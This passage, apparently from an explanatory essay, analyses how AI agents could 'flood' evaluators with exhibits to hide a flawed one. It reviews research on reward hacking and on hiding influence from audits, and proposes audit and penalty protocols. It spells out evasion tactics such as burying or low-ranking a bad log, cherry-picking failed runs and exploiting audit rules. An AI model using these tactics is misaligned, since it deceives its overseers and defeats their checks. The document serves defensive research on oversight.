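The evaluator also has to check the problems her assistants report. Suppose they have a 90% chance of flagging the bad log and a 10% chance of flagging each of the 199 accurate exhibits. She will receive about 21 warnings and can still check only five. If she can't tell which are most serious and picks at random, her chance of finding the bad log is about 22%, compared with 2.5% without assistants. But if the submitter expands the file to 2,000 exhibits, still with only one bad log, she will receive about 200 warnings and her chance will fall to about 2%.

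## How can flooding be told from thoroughness?

An evaluator can't tell flooding from thoroughness by the size of a file, because some true claims need hundreds of pieces of evidence. If a medical device is safe only when all 200 of its components work, a good report needs evidence about each one. An honest agent may also attach too much because it fears leaving something out, as cautious patent applicants do. And agents generate a lot of material just by working, as *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) notes.

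Longer answers are sometimes also better. *Legal Research Bench* (2026) compares AI agents' answers to legal questions with experts' reference answers, which average 536 words. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged about 2,320. Models that wrote more tended to be more accurate (a correlation of about 0.7), apparently because the more capable models also wrote longer answers. But GPT-5.5 had the second-best score with only about 990 words per answer. Most of the extra length came from headings, background and explanations of undisputed legal points. An evaluator who distrusted long answers would therefore have marked down some of the best ones, but treating length as a sign of care would have meant giving credit for headings and background.

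### Testing a single submission

An evaluator can ask whether the conclusion would change if part of the file were missing. She could remove dozens of the 199 accurate exhibits from the medical-device file without weakening the case that the shut-off works. If she removed the shut-off log, she would have no evidence that it works, so she should use one of her five checks on that log. In a thorough file, most exhibits are needed to answer some question.

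Statisticians use a similar test on data. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (2020) shows that removing less than 1% of the sample can reverse some results from high-profile economics studies. *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?* (2023) explains that the method estimates each data point's influence on the result, then removes the most influential points until the conclusion should change. Exhibits don't come with influence scores, so the evaluator needs a list of which exhibits support which claims.

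A clever submitter could defeat the removal test by attaching a chart, a video and a summary of the same faulty shut-off test, so that removing the log would seem to change nothing. An honest but disorganised agent might not say what each exhibit is for, so the evaluator couldn't tell what she would lose by removing one.

Grouping exhibits by source deals with simple copies and guards against correlation neglect. Suppose the 200 exhibits come from 25 test sessions, and opening a session's original log takes one check. If the evaluator picks five sessions at random, she has a 20% chance of reaching the faulty shut-off test, compared with 2.5% if she picks five exhibits. Grouping by software version would work even better, because the shut-off test would be the only one on the old version, but she would have to think of doing it.

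To get around grouping, a submitter could run the shut-off test on the wrong software on five different days, giving the evaluator five sessions with the same mistake. An honest agent can also mislead her if it doesn't record where its charts came from, because she may mistake copies for separate tests, or the reverse.

She could also ask for the three strongest exhibits and check whether they are enough to support the case. If the agent names the shut-off log, she can read it and find the problem. If it names the battery, alarm and casing tests, the case fails, because none of them shows that the device stops in an emergency. But three exhibits can't show that a device meets 50 safety requirements, so for a large claim it is fairer to ask for the strongest evidence on each critical requirement.

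The agent still chooses what to show. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) point out in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that AI debaters can choose which correct claims to present and in what order, even when the verdict is right. An agent could likewise name three flawless exhibits that avoid the weak point. A disorganised agent could make the same choice innocently, because the strongest exhibit is often not the most important one for the conclusion. The conclusion might depend most on the shut-off log, for example, even if the log is a single thin page.

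Finally, the evaluator can check whether the index leads to the evidence against the claim. For the medical device, it should lead to any failed runs and to the mismatch between the tested software and the version on sale. Seeing both sides seems to help people. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) measures "false trust", the share of wrong answers among the answers people judged correct. It was lowest when participants saw an answer's merits and demerits.

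A clever submitter could fill the section on adverse evidence with trivial problems, such as a scratched casing. A disorganised one might attach the failed runs but leave them out of the index. An agent that never noticed the change of software would honestly report no adverse evidence. Such oversights could be common, since *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no expression of doubt.

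### A precedent from company earnings calls

Courts can infer bad faith from how a party chose its documents, but a single report gives an evaluator little evidence of it. With many reports, researchers can estimate how much material each task needed and check whether the reports included more. Accounting researchers have taken a similar approach to companies' complex language, which managers may use either to hide bad news or to describe a complicated business accurately.

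In *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, Bushee, Gow and Taylor (2018) studied quarterly earnings calls, in which managers present results and then answer analysts' questions. The analysts discuss the same business but have little reason to obscure it, so their language gives a benchmark for how much complexity the subject needs.

The researchers measured complexity with the Fog index:

Fog = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of words with more than two syllables).

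They then estimated an equation of this form:

manager's Fog = constant + b × analysts' Fog + effects of business complexity + remainder.

The measures of business complexity included the company's size, debt, acquisitions and research spending. Bushee and colleagues treated the part of a manager's Fog score that the equation predicted as information, and the rest as obfuscation. For example, if a manager's answers averaged 20 words per sentence and 15.5% long words, their Fog score would be 14.2. If the equation predicted 12.7, the other 1.5 would count as obfuscation.

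To test these labels, the researchers looked at information asymmetry, the gap between what different people know about a company. They measured it by how hard the shares were to trade without moving the price. If the labels were right, information should narrow the gap and obfuscation should widen it.

Greater total complexity went with a wider gap in presentations but a narrower one in answers to questions. When the researchers separated the two components, information went with a narrower gap and obfuscation with a wider one in both parts of the call. The pattern held when they controlled for the number of words spoken and when they compared calls by the same manager. Arnold (2018), in a digest also titled *Linguistic Complexity in Firm Disclosures*, reports that the study covered 60,172 calls from 2002 to 2011, and that obfuscation accounted for a fall in liquidity of as much as 12% at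 median values. Even at poorly performing companies, complex language usually contained both obfuscation and information.

A follow-up by Huang and Bushee (2019), *Do Analysts and Investors Efficiently Respond to Managerial Linguistic Complexity*, used what happened after almost 30,000 calls from 2006 to 2016 as another check. Earnings growth over the next year tended to be weaker after obfuscation and stronger after informative complexity. Analysts adjusted their forecasts in the right direction for both. Share prices fell promptly after obfuscation but responded to informative complexity only after a delay.

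One weakness of the method is that the remainder contains everything the equation misses, so a manager who raised a complicated matter that no analyst asked about could appear to be obfuscating. The benchmark also depends partly on the managers, because Huang and Bushee assume that analysts ask simpler questions when a manager doesn't engage with them. Finally, the Fog index may be a proxy for the quantity of numbers in a disclosure, which Siano and Wysocki found largely accounts for earlier results linking readability to economic outcomes.

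To apply the method to AI, researchers could ask experts who gain nothing from approval to report on the same tasks as the agent. The researchers would use the experts' number of exhibits and the difficulty of the task to predict the agent's number, then check whether the agent exceeded the prediction by more in reports that were wrong. An excess alone would be weak evidence of flooding, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote more than four times as much as the legal experts mostly because of structure and style.

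### Comparing a model's right and wrong answers

A simpler test compares how much evidence a model supplies when it is right and when it is wrong, using tasks with known answers. The comparison is misleading unless the tasks are equally difficult. Suppose an agent always attaches 20 exhibits to an easy task and 100 to a hard one, and gets 90% of easy tasks and 30% of hard ones right. With equal numbers of each, its correct reports average

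(0.9 × 20 + 0.3 × 100) / (0.9 + 0.3) = 40 exhibits,

while its wrong reports average 90. The agent looks as though it pads its mistakes, but it is only responding to difficulty.

Su, Healey and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with two small reasoning models in *Between Underthinking and Overthinking*. On one set of mathematics problems, the first model's correct responses averaged about 2,460 tokens and its wrong ones about 6,106, but its longest responses were to questions it got wrong on all ten attempts. To hold difficulty constant, the researchers also compared the ten responses to each question. Accuracy peaked somewhere between the shortest and the fourth-shortest response, depending on the model and problem set, and then declined. The 8,000-token limit may have caused some of the decline by cutting off long responses before they reached an answer.

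Other studies conflict on whether wrong responses are longer. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) found that they were for nearly every model it tested, even well below the length limit. *KAIO* (2025), which used difficult Korean questions, found no detectable difference for most models. GPT-5 averaged 8,807 tokens when it was right and 5,532 when it was wrong. None of these studies counted the evidence items a model gave to a judge, and a model can reason at length but submit a short report.

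Researchers could test for flooding by giving an agent the same task many times, choosing tasks that it sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong. They would count the exhibits in each report and, within each task, compare the average for correct attempts with the average for incorrect ones. They should keep the agent's tools and instructions the same, since a change in either could affect the length of its reports.

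An agent that attached more exhibits when it was wrong might still be honest. It might add caveats because it was unsure. *Wrong with Confidence* found that models expressed doubt in 24.7% of wrong answers and 11.1% of correct ones. Or the agent might have run into trouble, carried out more tests and attached all the results. Researchers could check this second explanation by recording everything the agent produced. If it produced 150 logs every time but attached ten when it was right and all 150 when it was wrong, extra testing would not explain the difference.

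### Changing only the volume

An agent that always attaches 200 exhibits would pass the comparison between right and wrong answers, but it could still be flooding its judges. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of exhibits and measure the effect on the judges' decisions.

Researchers could start with pairs of reports on the same task, one right and one wrong, where the wrong report contains one decisive bad exhibit. They would then make versions of each report with 10, 50 and 200 exhibits by adding accurate, relevant material. Each judge would see one version of a report, chosen at random, and have 30 minutes to accept or reject it. Another group would have time to read everything. The researchers would measure how often judges accept wrong reports and how often they reject right ones.

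Flooding would make judges accept wrong reports more often with the 200-exhibit version than with the 10-exhibit version, and more often than judges with unlimited time. If judges with unlimited time made as many mistakes, the problem would lie in the evidence itself, not its volume. The researchers would need about 360 independent judgements of wrong reports for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false acceptance from 30% to 40%.

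Experiments with shorter material show why both kinds of error should be measured. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 179 people how likely an AI's answer was to be correct. For some questions, they saw only the answer and a statement of how sure the AI was, and for others they also saw a short or long explanation. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The long explanations typically had only 64 to 115 words.

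*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of 14 AI judges, which assessed answers to questions about images. When the researchers added a plausible explanation to each answer without changing the answer itself, the judges accepted more of the wrong answers (70.3%, up from 57.6%) and rejected fewer of the correct ones (12.6%, down from 23.3%). Because these changes largely cancelled out, overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

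Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory, which separates a judge's ability to tell right from wrong from her willingness to accept. If R is the share of wrong answers she rejects and W is the share of right answers she rejects, then

ability = z(R) − z(W)

strictness = ½ × [z(R) + z(W)],

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. Explanations made the AI judges less strict on average, with no clear change in their ability.

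Flooding could make judges less strict, or less able to tell right reports from wrong ones. If the volume of material only makes the agent seem careful, judges accept more reports of both kinds. If it hides the flaw in a wrong report, they accept more wrong reports but no more right ones.

Extra material can also be useful. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answering law-school admission questions agreed with 89.2% of an AI's correct answers and overruled 47.5% of its wrong ones when they saw its explanation as well as its answer. Both rates were the highest for any type of help tested.

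The table combines the two experiments. The middle column describes judges with limited time, and the flooding rows assume that judges who can read everything don't make the same mistakes.

| Exhibits attached when wrong, compared with when right | Effect of a larger file on judges | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same | No change | Verbose habit |
| Same | More false acceptance | Flooding in every report |
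| More | More false acceptance | Flooding concentrated in wrong reports |
| More | No change | Uncertainty or extra testing |
| Same or more | Less false acceptance and no more false rejection | Thoroughness |

Neither flooding pattern would prove that the agent had a plan. To look for one, researchers could tell the agent in some runs that the evaluator has five hours and in others that she has a month, then check whether the number of exhibits changes.

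Keeping the quality of the evidence fixed may be the hardest part. *One Bias After Another* (2026) describes a test of reward models in which an AI made solutions two or three times longer but kept the same final answer. Four of the five reward models picked the correct solution more often when it was the concise one, while the fifth strongly favoured verbose correct solutions. But the AI was told to add explanation and context, so the rewriting could have changed the quality as well as the length. Researchers who add exhibits to a report face the same risk, and their additions may also be less persuasive than those an agent would choose. They could partly avoid these problems by cutting down the agent's own 200-exhibit reports instead.

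Difficulty can affect the results even when every run uses the same task. An early mistake may make the rest of the task harder, and the agent may need more evidence to make sense of what went wrong. The wrong reports would then be longer for an honest reason, and matching the tasks couldn't correct for this.

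## How can an evaluation protocol penalize flooding?

An evaluator can set rules in advance under which an extra exhibit hurts the agent more than it helps. The rules apply whether the agent attaches exhibits out of habit or by design, so she doesn't need to prove that it is flooding her before she acts. The table lists six such rules.

| Rule | What it makes costly | Likely way around it |
|---|---|---|
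| Cap on exhibits | Exceeding the limit | Packing more into each exhibit, or omitting bad results |
| Charge per exhibit, or length penalty | Every addition | The same, or dropping caveats |
| Duty to rank and index | Leaving the sorting to the judge | Ranking the weak exhibit low |
| Scoring by the weakest necessary exhibit | Relying on a weak exhibit | Calling that exhibit unnecessary |
| Counting unchecked support as absent | Making a claim too broad to check | Steering the judge towards good exhibits |
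| Random audits with a penalty | Including a bad exhibit | Making errors hard to recognise |

### Caps and charges

Capping the number of exhibits keeps spot checks effective. If the medical-device evaluator checks five exhibits at random, a cap of 10 keeps the chance of finding a single bad one at 50% or better. The right cap is hard to choose, though. An agent can't show that a device meets 50 safety requirements with 10 exhibits, and a cap high enough for that device would let the agent submit many unnecessary exhibits for a simpler one. A cap of two exhibits per requirement would suit both devices, provided the evaluator writes the list of requirements. Otherwise the agent could raise its limit by splitting one requirement into several.

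A charge lets the size of the file vary. In the earlier training example, where one device in five is unsafe and the judge makes five random checks, the agent's average reward for n exhibits is 1 − 1/n. If the developer subtracts c for each exhibit, the average becomes

1 − 1/n − cn,

which is highest when n = 1/√c. The earlier charge of 0.0005 makes 200 exhibits no better than 10, but the agent does best with about 45. To make 10 the best size, the developer would have to charge 0.01, which is 20 times as much, and every honest 10-exhibit report would lose a tenth of a point. Small charges are therefore a cheap way to get rid of enormous files but a poor way to keep files small.

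A flat charge also gives the agent a reason to leave out failed test runs first, since they reduce its chance of approval as well as adding to the charge. The evaluator could avoid this by exempting adverse results and any records she asked for. The charge should also keep rising with the size of the file, unlike the patent office's fee, which stops rising past 200 items.

Developers have tried penalizing extra items in training, but in lists of answers rather than in evidence. *AffectGPT-RL* (2026) describes a model that names the emotions it recognises. The scoring method ignored synonyms, so each extra word could only improve the model's chance of matching the right answer, and the model learned to produce long lists. The researchers then multiplied the reward by a penalty based on the number of emotion words. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) proposes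 a similar penalty for medical models that exploit the reward for list answers. Flooding differs from both cases because the extra items help by hiding a wrong item, not by making it more likely that one is right.

### Why audits shouldn't simply follow the agent's ranking

If the agent has to rank its exhibits by importance, the obvious policy of checking the ones at the top can backfire. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) shows how. In its setting, a model answers a question and then reports how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A verifier changes some of those parts, sees whether the answer changes, and deducts points for any gap between the reported and measured influence.

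Each measurement uses only three trials by default, so even a truthful report usually loses some points when the verifier checks it. If the verifier mostly checks the parts that the model calls important, the model can avoid deductions by calling parts unimportant. A simulated agent that maximised its score reported 63.1% of the parts truthfully and the other 36.9% as having no influence. Adding a bonus for each reported part led the agent to claim influence for parts that had none.

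The remedy required no additional checks. When the verifier assigned 10% of its checks without regard to the report, the simulated agent reported about 98% of the parts truthfully.

Zhang and colleagues also gave five commercial language models a menu of possible reports. When the menu showed each report's expected payoff, the models overwhelmingly chose to hide influence if the checks depended on the report, and to tell the truth if they didn't. When the menu didn't show the payoffs, the models adapted much less. Current models may not find the loophole on their own, but training that rewarded them according to these payoffs could teach it to them.

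An evaluator who always opens the top five exhibits gives the agent a reason to rank the shut-off log sixth. She should reserve some checks for exhibits she chooses herself or picks at random.

### Scoring by the weakest exhibit

If a judge adds up the merits of the exhibits, 199 good ones easily outweigh one bad one. If she instead scores the report by its weakest necessary exhibit, the shut-off log determines its score, and adding another certificate can't raise it.

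Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared these two ways of scoring when training models to solve mathematics problems. A reward model scored each step of a solution. Training that added up the scores collapsed by training step 25. The model could earn points by writing steps that scored well, such as general thinking about the problem, without solving it. By training step 80, its average score on five sets of test problems had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. Training that counted only the worst step's score was stable for more than 200 training steps, and the average rose to 49.3.

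Scoring by the weakest step delayed the exploitation but didn't prevent it. Around training step 270, the model began to give empty or irrelevant answers such as "Thank you", which the reward model mistakenly scored highly. The best result, an average of 53.3, came from combining this scoring rule with checks of final answers against the correct ones on a tenth of the problems.

The evaluator also has to decide which exhibits are necessary, because an agent given that choice might describe the shut-off log as background. For claims that can survive a few errors, such as one supported by most of a large set of studies, the sensitivity rule from AI debate is more suitable than scoring by the single worst item.

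### Giving no credit for unchecked exhibits

An evaluator who has read only five of 200 exhibits can't tell which is the weakest. She can respond by deciding as though the other 195 did not exist. The agent then gains nothing by attaching them, unless they affect which five she opens. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) uses a related rule for communication between AI agents, in which a validator checks randomly selected types of claim. It argues that even partial audits can discipline what agents say if the receiver systematically discounts proposals it can't verify.

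The rule limits how much an agent can claim. With five checks, the evaluator might approve the shut-off and four other functions, but she couldn't approve all 50 safety requirements. She would have to grant a narrower approval or find more time.

The rule is too strict for some claims. If the agent claims only that fewer than 5% of its logs contain errors, the evaluator can learn something about the logs she didn't open by checking a random sample. If 5% of the logs in a large file contained errors, 60 randomly chosen logs would all be error-free less than 5% of the time. But a low error rate wouldn't show that the shut-off log was accurate.

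### How large must the penalty be?

A penalty can discourage an agent from submitting a bad exhibit even if the evaluator usually misses it. Let G be the value of acceptance to the agent, L the penalty if the evaluator catches the bad exhibit, and d her chance of catching it. An agent that admits the failure gets zero. One that submits the bad exhibit gets, on average,

(1 − d)G − dL.

Submitting it doesn't pay if this is zero or less, which requires

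L ≥ G(1 − d)/d.

The table applies this to a file with one bad exhibit.

| Exhibits | Random checks | Chance of catching the bad exhibit | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 50% | G |
| 50 | 5 | 10% | 9G |
| 200 | 5 | 2.5% | 39G |
| 200 | 20 | 10% | 9G |
| 2,000 | 200 | 10% | 9G |

If the evaluator makes a fixed number of checks, the agent can weaken any given penalty by enlarging the file. Auditing 10% of every submission removes that advantage, because the penalty needed is 9G at every size. But larger files then require more checks. If the evaluator can make only five, the rule in effect caps files at 50 exhibits unless the submitter pays for more checks.

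The formula doesn't require an agent that calculates, because a penalty during training can also weaken a habit.

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) starts from Becker's 1968 theory that people weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. The paper points out a complication when auditors also respond to incentives. As penalties discourage misconduct, auditors find less of it and have less reason to keep looking.

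In the model's mixed equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behaviour, the share of honest work is

(reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + cost of a false alarm).

The honest share does not depend on the agent's penalty. Suppose an auditor earns 10 points for each catch, loses 1 point for each audit and loses 5 for flagging sound work. The honest share is then (10 − 1)/(10 + 5), or 60%. Doubling the gap between the agent's reward and its punishment halves the rate of auditing but leaves the honest share at 60%. An evaluator can prevent this drop in auditing by committing to a number of checks in advance and completing them even when she finds nothing wrong.

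The equilibrium is not generally stable, so Agarwal and colleagues adjust both sides' rewards during training. They report that this reduced a small coding model's hallucinations by up to 52%. The result supports adjusting the rewards but doesn't show how large a penalty should be.

### What penalties cost honest agents

Honest agents make mistakes too. If each exhibit independently has a 1% chance of containing an error, 20 checks find at least one error

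1 − 0.99²⁰ = 18%

of the time. Suppose the evaluator rejects the report and imposes the 9G penalty whenever this happens. An honest agent with a safe device and 200 exhibits would then expect 0.82G − (0.18 × 9G), a loss of about 0.8G. It would do better not to submit the report.

The penalty therefore has to depend on how serious the error is. A mistyped date in a battery log needs a correction, while a shut-off test run on the wrong software changes the decision. If one error in 50 is serious enough to change the decision, 20 checks find a serious one about 0.4% of the time, and the honest agent expects to keep about 0.96G. The evaluator should define serious errors before she sees the report, because afterwards the agent has an incentive to call its errors minor.

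### Testing audits and penalties in training

In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested random audits with a penalty on a four-billion-parameter model that was learning to solve programming problems. The model could cheat by supplying its own test function. A quick check accepted these cheats, but the problem's real tests exposed them. At the start, about a quarter of the model's answers were cheats.

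A passing answer earned 3.5 points, an ordinary failure 0.5 and a cheat that the audit caught −2.5, so G and L were both 3 points. The researchers audited a random third of the passing answers. At that rate, the formula requires a penalty of about 2G, so the actual penalty was about half as large as needed. Cheating spread, as the formula would predict. Over the last ten of 40 training steps, 46% to 56% of answers were cheats across three runs, compared with 53% without audits.

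Auditing selectively worked much better. The training method produces 16 answers to each problem and strengthens those that score above the group's average, so a cheating answer gets the strongest boost when few others in its group score as well. With the same penalty and the same limit of a third, auditing the groups with the fewest passing answers first almost eliminated cheating within about ten steps in all three runs. It also used about half as many real-test checks, because fewer answers passed once cheating declined.

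Raising the penalty alone was less reliable. In one set of runs, each passing answer had a 40% chance of an audit and the penalty was 4G, above the 1.5G the formula requires. Cheating persisted in both runs that audited whole groups. Of the two runs that audited answers individually, one suppressed cheating and the other ended with a cheating rate of 13.7%.

Part of the explanation is that the training method divides each answer's distance from the group average by the spread of scores in the group, and a huge penalty increases both. In a group of 16, the push against one heavily penalized answer can therefore never exceed 3.75 units, however large the penalty. Each of the other 15 answers, including any cheats that escaped the audit, gets a push of about 0.25 in its favour.

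On a second task, solving arithmetic puzzles, Li and colleagues turned off this division and raised the penalty to about six times the gain. Random audits of 28% of passing answers then reduced cheating to below 1%. But the models solved new puzzles at a rate 6 to 12 percentage points lower than models trained with selective audits. The researchers attribute much of this loss to the randomness of rare, large corrections.

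In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) use theory and smaller experiments to reach a compatible conclusion, that partial audits can reduce accepted errors and increase correct answers if the correction outweighs the pressure towards errors. They also show why some audits are necessary, since ordinary training generally does not provide enough information to identify the errors that a faulty checker accepts.

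These results concern cheating on tests, not oversized files. Li and colleagues also used small models and a strong check that was reliable and needed fairly few resources. An evaluator of safety reports may not have such a check.

### What a length penalty can change besides length

A length penalty can make a model worse in ways its developer isn't measuring. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) is named for cases where correcting one bias in the reward shifts training pressure onto another bias.

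They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against a leading reward model and subtracted zero, four or eight points for every 100 tokens in an answer. They ran each version four times. The table compares the results with no penalty and with the eight-point penalty.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
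| Chance that a right answer carries more confidence than a wrong one | 72% | 65% |
| Accuracy on open-ended factual questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but the model became more confident and less accurate on open-ended questions. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who tested only those would have missed the problem. Training without the penalty changed neither confidence nor open-ended accuracy, which suggests that the penalty caused both changes.

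A model under pressure to be brief might drop its caveats, which reward models tend to mark down anyway. *One Bias After Another*, which shares several authors with the penalty experiment, tested five reward models for this tendency. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it included an expression of doubt. When the correct answer began with an expression of doubt, their accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

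The same study suggests that developers have overcorrected for length, because the four reward models that did better with concise solutions were trained on data curated to remove the preference for long answers. The researchers reduced the length bias by removing the part of each model's internal signal that tracked length, and the models' accuracy did not fall significantly. A similar edit did not fix sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user. Even when the reward models could identify the right answer unaided, they favoured a user's wrong suggestion between 24% and 63% of the time.

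A preference for short answers might also favour flattery. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 AI responses to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter on average, after accounting for the model and the prompt. However, sycophancy did not rise significantly in the penalty experiment.

Some length controls seem to do less harm. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) reports that standard training raised the average length of one model's answers on a chat benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A method that rescales the reward according to length kept the average at 1,178 tokens, while the model's score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. But a higher chat score doesn't show whether the model also became overconfident.

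Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moved the problem elsewhere, because the trained model writes different answers and the side effects appear in those. They surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule out such a side effect. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a model or select answers, then measuring length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness together.

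The same advice would apply to a penalty on exhibits. A developer would have to train an agent under the penalty and examine its reports, because even if the penalty ranked old reports correctly, that wouldn't show how the agent would change its behavior in response.

### Likely substitutes for volume

An agent could get around a cap on the number of exhibits by putting more into each one. Suppose the cap is 10 and the agent merges its 200 logs into 10 exhibits of 20. If checking a log takes an hour, an evaluator with five hours can check only five logs, so her chance of finding the bad one is still 2.5%. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar response when one version of their scoring unintentionally favoured solutions with fewer steps. The model learned to write a single, extremely long step. A cap or penalty should therefore be based on the time exhibits take to check, not the number of exhibits.

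The work itself could also become more complex, like the tangled code in the experiment by Wen and colleagues. Persson's model suggests that disclosure rules can't prevent this. An evaluator could instead limit the design, such as by requiring an emergency shut-off that works independently of the rest of the software.

An agent's most direct response to a cap is to cherry-pick. In the earlier example of a shut-off that passed only two of ten tests, the agent could omit the eight failures and plausibly cite the cap as its reason. A full archive kept outside the submission would protect against this, as long as the agent can't edit it. The evaluator wouldn't have to read the whole archive, because checking one of the ten runs at random would have an 80% chance of revealing a failure.

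### A proposed protocol for the medical device

The following proposed protocol combines several of these rules. It assumes the evaluator has time for five one-hour checks.

1. Before testing begins, the evaluator names three critical requirements: the emergency shut-off, the alarm and the battery's temperature limit. She also says what every log must record, including the software version.
2. The test equipment saves every run, including failures, to an archive that the agent can't edit.
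3. The agent submits one exhibit for each critical requirement, short enough to check in an hour. It adds an index of the archive that puts failures and other adverse results first.
4. A simple program compares the software version in every log with the version on sale. Separate AI judges then search the archive for evidence against each critical requirement.
5. The evaluator checks the three critical exhibits, the most serious warning from the program or the judges, and one run picked at random.
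6. The weakest critical requirement decides the result. Exhibits that she hasn't checked earn no credit, and her approval covers only these three requirements.
7. If she finds an error that would change her decision, she rejects the report and the developer applies a penalty when it next trains the agent. For a minor error, the agent only has to make a correction.

In the running example, the program would flag the shut-off log because it records the wrong software version. If the program failed, the evaluator would still open the log. If she recognises the fault only 40% of the time, the penalty needed is 1.5G. It would be 99G if she picked five of 200 exhibits at random and recognised the fault at the same rate.

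The protocol is much less effective against a fault she didn't anticipate. If the fault affects one run in 200 and nothing flags it, her single random check has a 0.5% chance of selecting an affected run, and the penalty must be at least 199G. The random check is better at exposing widespread problems, such as an index that often leaves out failures.

Researchers have tested some parts of the protocol separately. Li and colleagues tested penalties and selective audits on code, and Zhang and colleagues tested checks that don't depend on the agent's report. In mathematics, Cheng and colleagues tested scoring by the weakest step, and Akinwande and colleagues tested dividing criteria among AI judges. None of these experiments used large evidence files or combined the rules, and none tested the protected archive or the rule against crediting unchecked exhibits. A trial could give some evaluators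 the agent's original 200-exhibit report and have others use the protocol, with five hours each, and compare how often the two groups approve unsafe devices and reject safe ones.
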